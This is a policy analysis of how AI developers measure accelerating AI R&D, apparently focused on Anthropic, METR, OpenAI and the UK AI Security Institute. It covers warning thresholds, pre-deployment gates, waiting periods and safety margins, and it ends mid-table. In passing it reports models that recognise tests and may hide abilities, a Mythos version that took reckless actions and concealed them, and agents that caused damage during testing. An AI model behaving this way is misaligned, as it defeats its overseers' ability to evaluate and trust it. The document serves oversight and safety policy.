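The main reason was that the company's responsible scaling officer judged, based on daily use, that the model was not close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic acknowledged that outsiders would find it hard to see the basis for this judgement. It was less confident in the conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three more months of work on the surrounding software.

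METR (2026) has criticised this kind of evidence. In May it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

Counting code is more objective, but it measures only part of the work. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that, if code quality had not fallen, coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic could get done. Some of his colleagues at METR dispute his assumptions. Even if he is right, the pace of progress could have risen by much less.

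### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR measured the pace of AI R&D from inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked there from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work.

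METR's team held about 15 interviews and saw a great deal of Anthropic's internal data. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's list of that data, which includes test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and headcount, staff surveys, counts of code, and spending on AI agents. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also lacked unrestricted access to the company's internal systems and unreleased models.

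From its main measurement, METR estimates that Anthropic's index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking all its evidence together, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

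The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR had data on three unreleased models, called Models 2, 3 and 4, from training runs completed between July and October. According to thezvi, the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by a return to the old pace, but the recent internal models make that reading much harder to defend. An outsider following only public releases would therefore have had less reason to raise an alarm.

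The confidence interval does not cover all the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across reasonable ways of doing the analysis. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests this could be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The choice of analysis can determine whether an alarm is raised. With the settings in the example above, a pace of 1.9 times normal raises the alarm after about eight months, but a pace of 1.4 never does.

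METR's estimate of AI's share is more tentative. It guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI helped mainly by assisting researchers, since it could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

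Staff using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, roughly double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR calls such reports hard to interpret. They are also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's reasoning in April, which implied that doubling the pace of progress would require a productivity boost of around 40 times. If METR is right about AI's share of the acceleration, that reasoning probably underestimated how much progress a given boost produces, but if the reasoning was sound, AI is responsible for less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

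Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster too.

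Another limit is that Anthropic dropped, partway through, a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. A further limit is that one member of METR's team had a conflict of interest, having declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

### Other explanations for the speed-up

The index cannot identify the cause of a faster pace. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short blog posts begun in 2024, suggests that the faster improvement in Anthropic's models since late 2025 may have little to do with AI agents. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited AI agents for that change, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic may have gained from the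 same training method a year later.

A new training method would explain why each company seems to have sped up once, and it fits METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025. This explanation would be less convincing if Anthropic's pace kept rising, since a new method should give only one increase. METR's interviews and internal data also count against it, but the public cannot weigh the part that Anthropic redacted.

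In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a milder acceleration to 1.63 times the old pace, also fits well. The cumulative sum would raise the alarm at once if the jump were large enough, but would take about two years to detect the faster pace alone.

Some critics doubt that any of these trends describe useful work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with clear answers. He cites OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than forecasts based on benchmarks predict. METR agrees that the link between its measure and wider ability is uncertain. A developer could reduce this problem by tracking real work alongside the index and examining that work more closely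 when the index triggers an alarm.

### When the reading is close to the line

METR's estimate of 1.9 times the old pace is just below Anthropic's threshold of 2, which counts only the acceleration due to AI. At 1.9 times the old pace, each year brings an extra 0.9 of a normal year's progress. If AI is responsible for 80% of that extra progress, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. The same calculation gives 1.4 at the bottom of METR's confidence interval and 2.4 at the top, so we cannot tell from this evidence whether Anthropic is above or below the threshold.

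Anthropic and METR have described much the same evidence differently. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

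METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models as of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote, in a post quoted by thezvi, that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed. McCandlish has promised a report on where Anthropic stands in relation to its policy.

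A developer in this position could wait for a clearer reading, but if the pace has doubled, six months of waiting allows a year's worth of progress at the old pace. The measurement also lags, because the latest models have not yet had time to affect the slope. Anthropic designed the threshold to catch a feedback loop early, which is a good reason to act when a doubling is plausible rather than wait for proof. The simplest way to do that is to set the warning trigger below a doubling, with the gap determined by the safety margin needed.

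The developer should also decide in advance which calculation it will use. METR's reasonable alternatives gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, so a company that chose its method after seeing the results could pick the one it preferred from that range. If the policy counts only acceleration due to AI, it should also specify in advance what evidence would show that AI was the cause, and what happens if the evidence is inconclusive.

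### Revised doubling times for cyber skills

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, quickly had to revise its estimate of a trend in AI cybersecurity capability. It tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete on their own, measured by the time a human expert needs. It first estimated that this length doubled about every eight months, a figure the UK government published when it announced the institute's first report on AI trends.

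By February 2026, AISI had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The estimate is for tasks that models complete 80% of the time with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Task length grows about 2.8 times in a year at the earlier rate and nearly six times at the newer one.

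The revision greatly shortens warning time. Suppose a developer believes that models will become dangerous when they can complete tasks eight times as long as they can now. That takes three doublings, or 24 months at the first rate and about 14 at the second. The new estimate, made three months after the last, would leave the developer about ten fewer months to prepare.

The starting date affects these figures too. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports separate results from the research firm Lyptus, which found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024. Averaging over the longest available period gives a steadier estimate, but it underestimates the current pace if progress has sped up. A developer can check for this by comparing the estimate for a long period with one for a recent period.

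Then two more models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both of AISI's trends. When AISI published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* in May, it could not tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. If later models keep roughly the same lead, the gain was a single jump, but if their lead keeps growing, progress has accelerated and developers will have to shorten the time between tests again.

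## How can a sudden jump be caught before the model is used?

A developer can catch a sudden jump with a gate, a rule that nobody uses a new model until it passes certain tests. A trend line can't warn of a jump, because results stay on the trend until the jump has happened.

If a dangerous ability appeared all at once just after a test, the developer in the earlier example, which tested every three months and needed two months to respond, would leave the dangerous model in use for about five months. If that developer instead tested every new model before anyone used it, it would find the ability before then, however suddenly it appeared. The model's release would be delayed by two months while the developer responded, but nobody would be exposed to the danger.

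Waiting is safe only if the model can't cause harm in the meantime. Someone could steal its weights, or the model could cause damage during testing, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, promised stronger safeguards for more capable models, and other leading companies followed. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic also promised to define tests for the warning signs of the next danger level before it trained models at the current one. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had set thresholds for the next level but had dropped the promise of detailed tests. Such tests are most useful if they exist before the model does, because a developer surprised by a jump would otherwise have to write them while the finished model went unused and competitors kept releasing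 theirs.

### The gates in order

The developer can first catch a jump during training, by testing checkpoints. Suppose a run takes 100 days and a dangerous ability appears on day 42. Testing every ten days, rather than only at the end, lets the developer find it on day 50 and either halt the run or spend the remaining 50 days preparing safeguards.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes taking "snapshots" of the model during training. The company also tests a "helpful only" version without safeguards. Because this version refuses dangerous tasks less often, refusals are less likely to hide what the model can do.

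Checkpoint tests miss abilities that a half-trained model can't yet show, and any that later training or new tools will add. Fully assessing every checkpoint would also take too long. A developer can run a short set of tests each time and the full set only when the short one shows a jump. But a jump in a skill outside the short set would go unnoticed until the next gate.

That gate is a test of the finished model before internal deployment, so it can catch jumps from any stage of training. It is also the last chance to catch a model that could do harm without being released, for example by damaging the company's systems or greatly speeding up its AI research. The test often misses rare behaviour. If a model does something destructive in one task out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of showing it.

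A limited release in which selected users gave the same model 50,000 tasks would almost certainly show it. Outside users also bring problems and software that the testers didn't think of. But a developer usually picks these users because it trusts them, and trustworthy people seldom try to misuse a model, so their experience is weak evidence of what an attacker could do with it.

After general release, the developer can monitor use for signs of new abilities, such as those that come from a better harness, but this can only limit the harm because the public already has the model. Monitoring may miss misuse that looks like ordinary work or is spread across several accounts, and it cannot cover copies of published weights. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models in November 2026 until it becomes better at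 flagging misuse.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used several of these gates with Claude Mythos Preview. Early signs during training suggested the model would be very capable. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of a model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, before letting staff use it widely. The company wanted to be sure the model wouldn't damage its internal systems. An early version passed, and staff began using it on 24 February 2026.

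Internal use then showed behaviour that concerned the company. An extract posted as *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes a model so reliable that staff often gave it more freedom and less supervision than earlier models. But on rare occasions it took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and in a few cases earlier versions of it seemed to hide that they had done so. A one-day review is unlikely to catch behaviour that rare.

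Anthropic's tests also showed a large jump in cyber skills. Without human help, the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers. This ability can be used to repair software or to break into it. Anthropic did not release the model generally, but gave access to a small group of organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they use it only for cybersecurity. According to thezvi in *Claude Mythos*, this was the first time since OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 that a developer had initially withheld a model from the public entirely.

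Anthropic's decision to withhold the model did not come from its own policy, according to a footnote in the system card. The company judged that the catastrophic risks it assesses under the policy remained low, so a gate that checked only the policy's requirements would have let the model through. To catch a jump that its thresholds don't cover, a developer needs a broader rule, such as holding back any model whose results are far above expectations.

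Government testers also found a large gain. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports results on a simulated attack against a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates it would take humans 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 runs. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

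The average rose by six steps, while the number of completed runs went from none to three. The jump in completed runs comes partly from all-or-nothing scoring, as in the earlier 20-step example. Anyone counting steps would have seen that Claude Opus 4.6 was already halfway through, and would have had reason to expect that a later model might finish.

The number of runs matters too. If a model completes the attack 30% of the time, a tester who tries once has a 70% chance of seeing it fail. The chance that every try fails is still 34% with three tries and about 3% with ten. Long tests are expensive, so testers may want to run each one only a few times, but a dangerous model could then easily pass.

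The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones. It had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. The AI Security Institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once it had access to the network. But the test may also have understated the danger, because the model's performance was still improving when runs reached their limit of 100 million tokens.

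Some people doubted that the model was as dangerous as Anthropic claimed. According to Scientific American, some sceptics see Anthropic's warnings as business strategy. Epoch AI records another objection, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the model on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. That is some evidence that Anthropic overstated the danger, but safeguards or recent software fixes could also explain it.

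Withholding Mythos from February to June probably set Anthropic back. In an October post quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said it had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

### Why a dangerous model might pass

A model can pass every gate because testers elicited less of its capability than later users will. They may have made too few attempts, set too low a budget or used a poor harness. An attacker willing to use more than 100 million tokens on a run with Mythos Preview might have got further than the testers did. A gate is more reliable if testers put in at least as much effort as a determined attacker would and allow for abilities they could not elicit.

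A model may also recognise that it is being tested. It could then behave better than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately do worse to hide an ability, so a reassuring result is weaker evidence of safety. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

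Developers can make tests look more like ordinary work and compare the results with what they see in monitored use. They can also look inside the model for signs that it recognises a test without putting this into words. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview and experimented with suppressing those signs.

A model can also gain abilities after it has passed the gates, as users build better tools and developers update it. Mythos Preview at first failed a second simulated attack, called Cooling Tower, on an industrial control system, but a later version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. A developer should therefore send a model back through the gates after any substantial update, even if the earlier version could not complete the simulated attacks, and repeat some tests when better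 tools appear.

Adding more gates helps only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three gates misses a dangerous model 20% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three miss it less than 1% of the time. But if all three use the same prompts and harness, or if the model recognises all of them as tests, a model that gets past the first will probably get past the others, and the chance that all three miss it stays close to 20%.

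Finally, a gate doesn't help if the developer ignores the result. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed that developers share frontier models with a new outside standards body up to 30 days before release. Passing its assessment could later become mandatory in the United States. Tech Trenches objects in *The AI Regulator Funded by the Labs It Inspects* that AI companies would provide most of the body's money and help write its first tests. However, Hassabis wants the body to eventually create its own secret tests, which would be harder for companies to train models to pass. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi points out that the major developers already test their models before release, often with outside testers. He thinks the process lacks assurance that a bad result will have consequences.

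### Waiting periods

Gates depend on tests that can detect danger, but a waiting period delays the use of a new model whatever its test results, giving people time to study it even if the first tests find nothing. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, argued that developers should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, includes a waiting period meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Earlier in November, METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as before.

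After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Alignment, security and safety work are exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and may lengthen the wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). He wants a law that requires all frontier developers to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, and lets an agency extend the period substantially.

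Amodei proposed a waiting period because companies already use AI in many small ways to build AI, such as writing code to filter training data. He doesn't want to ban this, but he thinks it would be dangerous for models to build their own successors without human involvement or understanding. A waiting period separates the two without requiring anyone to decide how much AI help is too much. According to Freedom Bunker, he compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

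### How a wait slows the loop

Suppose a company has just finished a model and uses it to build the next one in 120 days. Each new model halves the time needed to build its successor, so the following ones take 60 days, 30, 15 and so on. If the company doesn't wait between models, six successors take about 236 days in total, and even an unlimited number would take no more than 240.

Now suppose the company must wait W days before using each model to build the next. Then n successors take at least n × W days, however fast the building becomes, so the company can build at most 365/W of them in a year.

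| Wait before each successor | Most successors in a year | Time to build six | Time for the sixth alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no limit | 236 days | 4 days |
| 14 days | 26 | 320 days | 18 days |
| 60 days | 6 | 596 days | 64 days |
| 90 days | 4 | 776 days | 94 days |

The wait has its largest effect late in the loop. A 14-day wait makes the first successor take 134 days instead of 120, but it makes the sixth take more than four times as long as it otherwise would. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* says that AI able to fully automate AI research might speed up software progress tenfold. It also lists some natural brakes, including the time needed to train each new model from scratch. A fixed wait would stay the same length even if better methods and faster computers shortened training.

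Real delays would be shorter than those in the table, which assumes that all work on the next model stops during the wait. Researchers could continue that work with the previous model's help. The wait also limits the number of generations but not the size of each one's gain, so a company could respond by making fewer, larger jumps.

How well the wait works depends heavily on which models count as advancing the frontier. The law would have to compare each model with the last one that went through a wait. Otherwise, a company could avoid the wait by making a series of small improvements.

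A wait also guarantees some warning time. If a developer needs two months to confirm a problem and respond, a 60-day wait gives it roughly enough time before the new model starts to influence the next one, but a 14-day wait is too short unless the developer extends it when a test raises concerns. Anthropic's rule also doesn't replace a gate before internal deployment, because it covers only research on capabilities. Staff could use a new model for security work on the first day, so they need to know beforehand whether it might damage their systems.

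In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) estimated the effect with a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumed that the 60-to-90-day wait starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model, which he calls generous. Under these assumptions, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If Anthropic's 14-day wait applied throughout instead, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. All these estimates are medians with wide uncertainty.

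### The six-week delay in pretraining

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, which is a gate before training starts. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

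Scripps News reports that Anthropic is using the time to move technical staff to safety, security and alignment, and to set up computing systems that better protect the weights. The company also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times. These repairs could reduce the harm from even an undetected jump by making the new model's weights harder to steal.

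The postponement slows progress much less. Lifland estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Research on capabilities continues in the meantime, and the company can use the results when training begins. The postponement also happens only once, unlike the 14-day wait.

Outsiders can't easily check the delay either. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date and that the company alone decides when it is ready. Anthropic had already told investors in an October filing that it had delayed a pretraining run by more than a month. Tech Trenches considers this good evidence that the company did postpone something, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk.

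The 14-day rule has the same weakness, and Anthropic also decides what counts as safety work. Safety work is hard to separate from work that improves capability. For example, a new model that finds errors in training code may make the next model both safer and more capable. An outside evaluator would need to see what staff used the new model for during the wait.

### Is the wait long enough?

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that 14 days is far too short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days. He had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, but after reading the November essay, he thought 85 would have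 been a fairer figure than 50.

Häggström's calculation is generous to Anthropic because it assumes no progress during the waits. By the same calculation, the proposed law would add 360 to 540 days. He acknowledges that Amodei favours these longer waits but objects that Anthropic won't adopt them unless its competitors do. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do.

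Lifland is more favourable. He thinks the 14-day rule has a small but real effect and gives Anthropic practice with the method. But he would make the waits longer and limit the computing power companies can use for AI research. He believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, probably under an international agreement.

The 14-day wait adds little delay. Its value as a gate depends on whether testers can learn enough in that time and whether the company will keep waiting if they find something. The wait is much longer than the 24 hours Anthropic allowed for its review of Mythos Preview in February. The agency's power to extend the wait may be the most important part of the proposed law, because the agency could delay the start of the next generation if it found a serious problem.

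A waiting period for each model also avoids the problem of timing a general pause. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, an essay by the blogger felipecalerof, argues that nobody can know exactly when a pause would do the most good, and that pausing too early would keep people from learning when the critical period is. It instead recommends limits that governments can adjust, with hard caps on computing power for risks that could arise suddenly and taxes for harms that grow smoothly. A waiting period is also adjustable, and it restarts with each new frontier model, so nobody has to predict which one will bring the jump.

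### Who gains from a slower frontier?

Some critics think these rules would protect the companies that are already ahead. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that when rules are made for developers who can afford many lawyers, the leading companies get to write them and shut others out. He also asks who would control the officials with the power to stop a model. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* made a similar objection to the September essay, arguing that young companies could not afford heavy regulation.

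This objection is stronger against compulsory tests and audits, which cost money, than against the wait. Most small companies would never have to wait, because the rule would apply only to frontier models with significantly greater capabilities. The wait could even help companies behind the leader, since they could keep working while the leader waited. But a newcomer that did reach the frontier would face the same wait as a company with plenty of other products to sell, so the definition of a frontier model would matter a lot.

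David Sacks, who chairs the US president's council of science and technology advisers, argues that the leading AI companies don't need a law to slow down. In his answer to Amodei's September essay, quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI set the pace, so they can slow down if their models frighten them. He thought they also had a commercial reason to do so, because customers want reliable products and the companies could face large claims for damage. Anthropic's 14-day rule and training delay partly meet his challenge. Amodei's answer, according to thezvi, is that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. The companies would still be liable for harm alongside the new rules.

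The opposite worry is that a slower company falls behind its rivals. Minyang Jiang, an executive at the lender Credibly, makes this point in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*. Amodei himself called a six-week delay "very substantial," since leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google, for example, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. A law that made every US developer wait would largely solve this problem within the United States, but it would not bind developers in China.

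ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind the US and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from US models and methods. If US companies held back each release for another six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap might not change much. Limits on using AI for AI research, such as a waiting period, would use up part of the US lead but probably not all of it. These estimates could change if Chinese developers came to depend less on following others.

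The danger that the waiting period is meant to guard against may also still be far off. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculates that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger for the loop to sustain itself, though he says he could be wrong. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, would first define when automated AI research becomes severely risky and slow it only after it passes that point. They warn against rules that put cautious developers at a disadvantage or concentrate power in a few companies.

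How much a company loses by waiting depends on how useful its newest model is for research. If it trains a frontier model every 120 days, a 14-day wait keeps the newest one out of capability research for about an eighth of that time, and a 90-day wait for three quarters. The company loses little if the new model adds little to what the old one could do. It loses much more when each model greatly speeds up research, which is also when the loop is most likely to be dangerous. The hardest case would be a model that makes researchers much faster without starting a runaway loop, because waiting would then slow research substantially without preventing a runaway.

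## How far below the danger level should thresholds be set?

A warning trigger should be far enough below the danger level for a developer to finish responding before any model gets there. Three things can use up that distance. AI keeps improving while the developer responds, a new model may score well above the last one, and a test may understate what a model can do. A simple formula makes an allowance for each:

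safety margin = (growth rate × response time) + largest plausible single step + measurement error

The developer adds the allowances together because it may need all of them at once. A model might score just below the trigger, so nobody acts. Its successor then scores a full step higher and crosses the trigger, and progress continues at the usual pace while the developer prepares its safeguards. If the tests also underestimate capability, the true level is higher still. A margin that covers all of this lets the developer finish the safeguards before capability reaches the danger level.

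### A margin in index points

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by about 15 points a year, so it would rise by about 5 points during a four-month response. The largest step from one record-holder to the next was 6.1 points, from OpenAI's o1-mini to its o1 in 2024. If we assume a score may also be 2 points too low, the margin is 5 + 6.1 + 2, or 13.1 points. A developer that believed danger began at 200 points, a figure invented for this example, would set the trigger at 186.9.

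| Case | Growth during response | Largest step | Error | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pace, four-month response | 5 | 6.1 | 2 | 13.1 |
| Doubled pace, four-month response | 10 | 6.1 | 2 | 18.1 |
| Doubled pace, one-month response | 2.5 | 6.1 | 2 | 10.6 |
| No more capable models until safeguards are ready | 0 | 6.1 | 2 | 8.1 |

At the normal pace, AI takes about ten and a half months to cross a margin of 13.1 points. A developer that kept the same margin after the pace doubled would have only about five months. The 18.1-point figure assumes that models arrive more often but still improve by no more than 6.1 points at a time. If the size of each improvement doubled as well, the margin would have to be 24.2 points.

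Future steps in capability may be larger than any so far. Suppose 20 steps have been recorded, and the next ones come from the same mixture of large and small. The chance that the next step is the largest yet is 1 in 21, or about 5%, but the chance that at least one of the next ten is larger than all 20 is 10 in 30, or one in three. A developer that expects to use the same trigger for several generations of models should therefore allow for a step larger than any recorded so far.

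The Epoch index doesn't measure danger, so this example shows only the method. A model could gain points by improving at mathematics without learning any more biology. A single dangerous skill can also jump further than an index that averages many skills. A developer would need to repeat the calculation for each danger, with a measure of that danger and its own record of past steps.

### How the frameworks handle margins

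Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, came closest to stating a margin as a number. It required tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method) and aimed for a sixfold safety buffer. If a model entered the buffer just after a test, its effective compute would have grown fourfold by the next test, leaving a further factor of 1.5 before the danger level. In a 100-day training run that uses computing power at a steady rate, the total grows by a factor of 1.5 over the last third of the run, so that margin would last about 33 days.

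The current policy has no such formula. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, describes a change from specific commitments to aspirational goals. In a follow-up post, thezvi explains that the new policy relies on flexibility and on Anthropic making a "strong argument" that the risk is acceptable. Anthropic is to publish a report on overall risk every three to six months. Six months of ordinary progress is 7.5 points on the Epoch index, more than half the margin in the example, so these reports can't replace tests of each new model.

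Google DeepMind builds its framework around critical capability levels. METR quotes its definition of these as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route. If Google DeepMind moves its alert thresholds because progress has sped up, it in effect widens the margin, as in the table's example of a doubled pace. But the framework states no minimum notice, so outsiders can't check whether the margin is large enough.

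OpenAI's High and Critical levels differ in kind. In biology, according to METR's comparison, a High model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. A Critical model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or can complete the whole engineering process without human help when connected to the right equipment. Reaching High is a warning that Critical may follow, but nobody can say how many months or test points separate the two, and a single large gain in capability might take a model from one to the other.

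Microsoft also describes its levels in words, because it wants flexibility while understanding of the risks is still developing. xAI and Magic, a coding company, rely much more on benchmark scores. A developer can calculate a margin from scores, but the result is only as good as the benchmark. If the level is described in words, the developer has to argue that the margin is large enough.

The European Union's Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires signatories to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The Code also calls for a safety margin that allows for capability gains after the assessment, for tests that don't bring out a model's full ability, and for safeguards that fail. The first two resemble the growth and error terms in the formula. The third is a useful addition because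 a response can be on time and still not work. The Code leaves the size of the margin to each company.

### GPT-6 Astra: acting before the answer was known

OpenAI's Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra, shows what a developer can do when a model may already have crossed a threshold. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, with little or no human guidance, it can find unknown flaws in secure systems or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets.

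On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical. OpenAI nevertheless paused all work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, including isolated test environments, limited access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for the weights. Mint called the slowdown one of the first times a developer had publicly held back a model's development over security concerns.

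The pause was still delaying researchers on 18 August, when many projects involving Astra or cybersecurity remained on hold, according to The Free Press Journal. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said the work would stay on hold until it met the new requirements, however long that took.

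On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, the first model it had placed at this level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could find new weaknesses in a wide range of well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without step-by-step human direction, given suitable tools and access. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later with its most advanced cyber functions restricted, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

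OpenAI acted on 7 August, so the stricter controls were in force, or the work was on hold, for 25 days before it reached its conclusion. This mattered because the Critical level requires safeguards during development. But Astra probably already had the ability on 7 August, so those 25 days gave no advance warning. A trigger set with a margin would have gone off for an earlier, weaker model.

Some work was stopped because of doubt about the model's capabilities, but Astra was launched even though outside testers had doubts about whether it was safe.

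AI companies have acted on doubt about capabilities before. Help Net Security notes that OpenAI did so in 2025, when its models began to show advanced skills in biology. Anthropic similarly applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

### The price of treating doubt as a trigger

A developer that waits for proof of danger will miss many dangerous models because of random test error alone. The table compares three alarm thresholds, assuming that test errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 index points.

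| Alarm set at | Chance of missing a model exactly at the danger level | Chance of a false alarm for a model 4 points below it | How much earlier the alarm comes at the normal pace |
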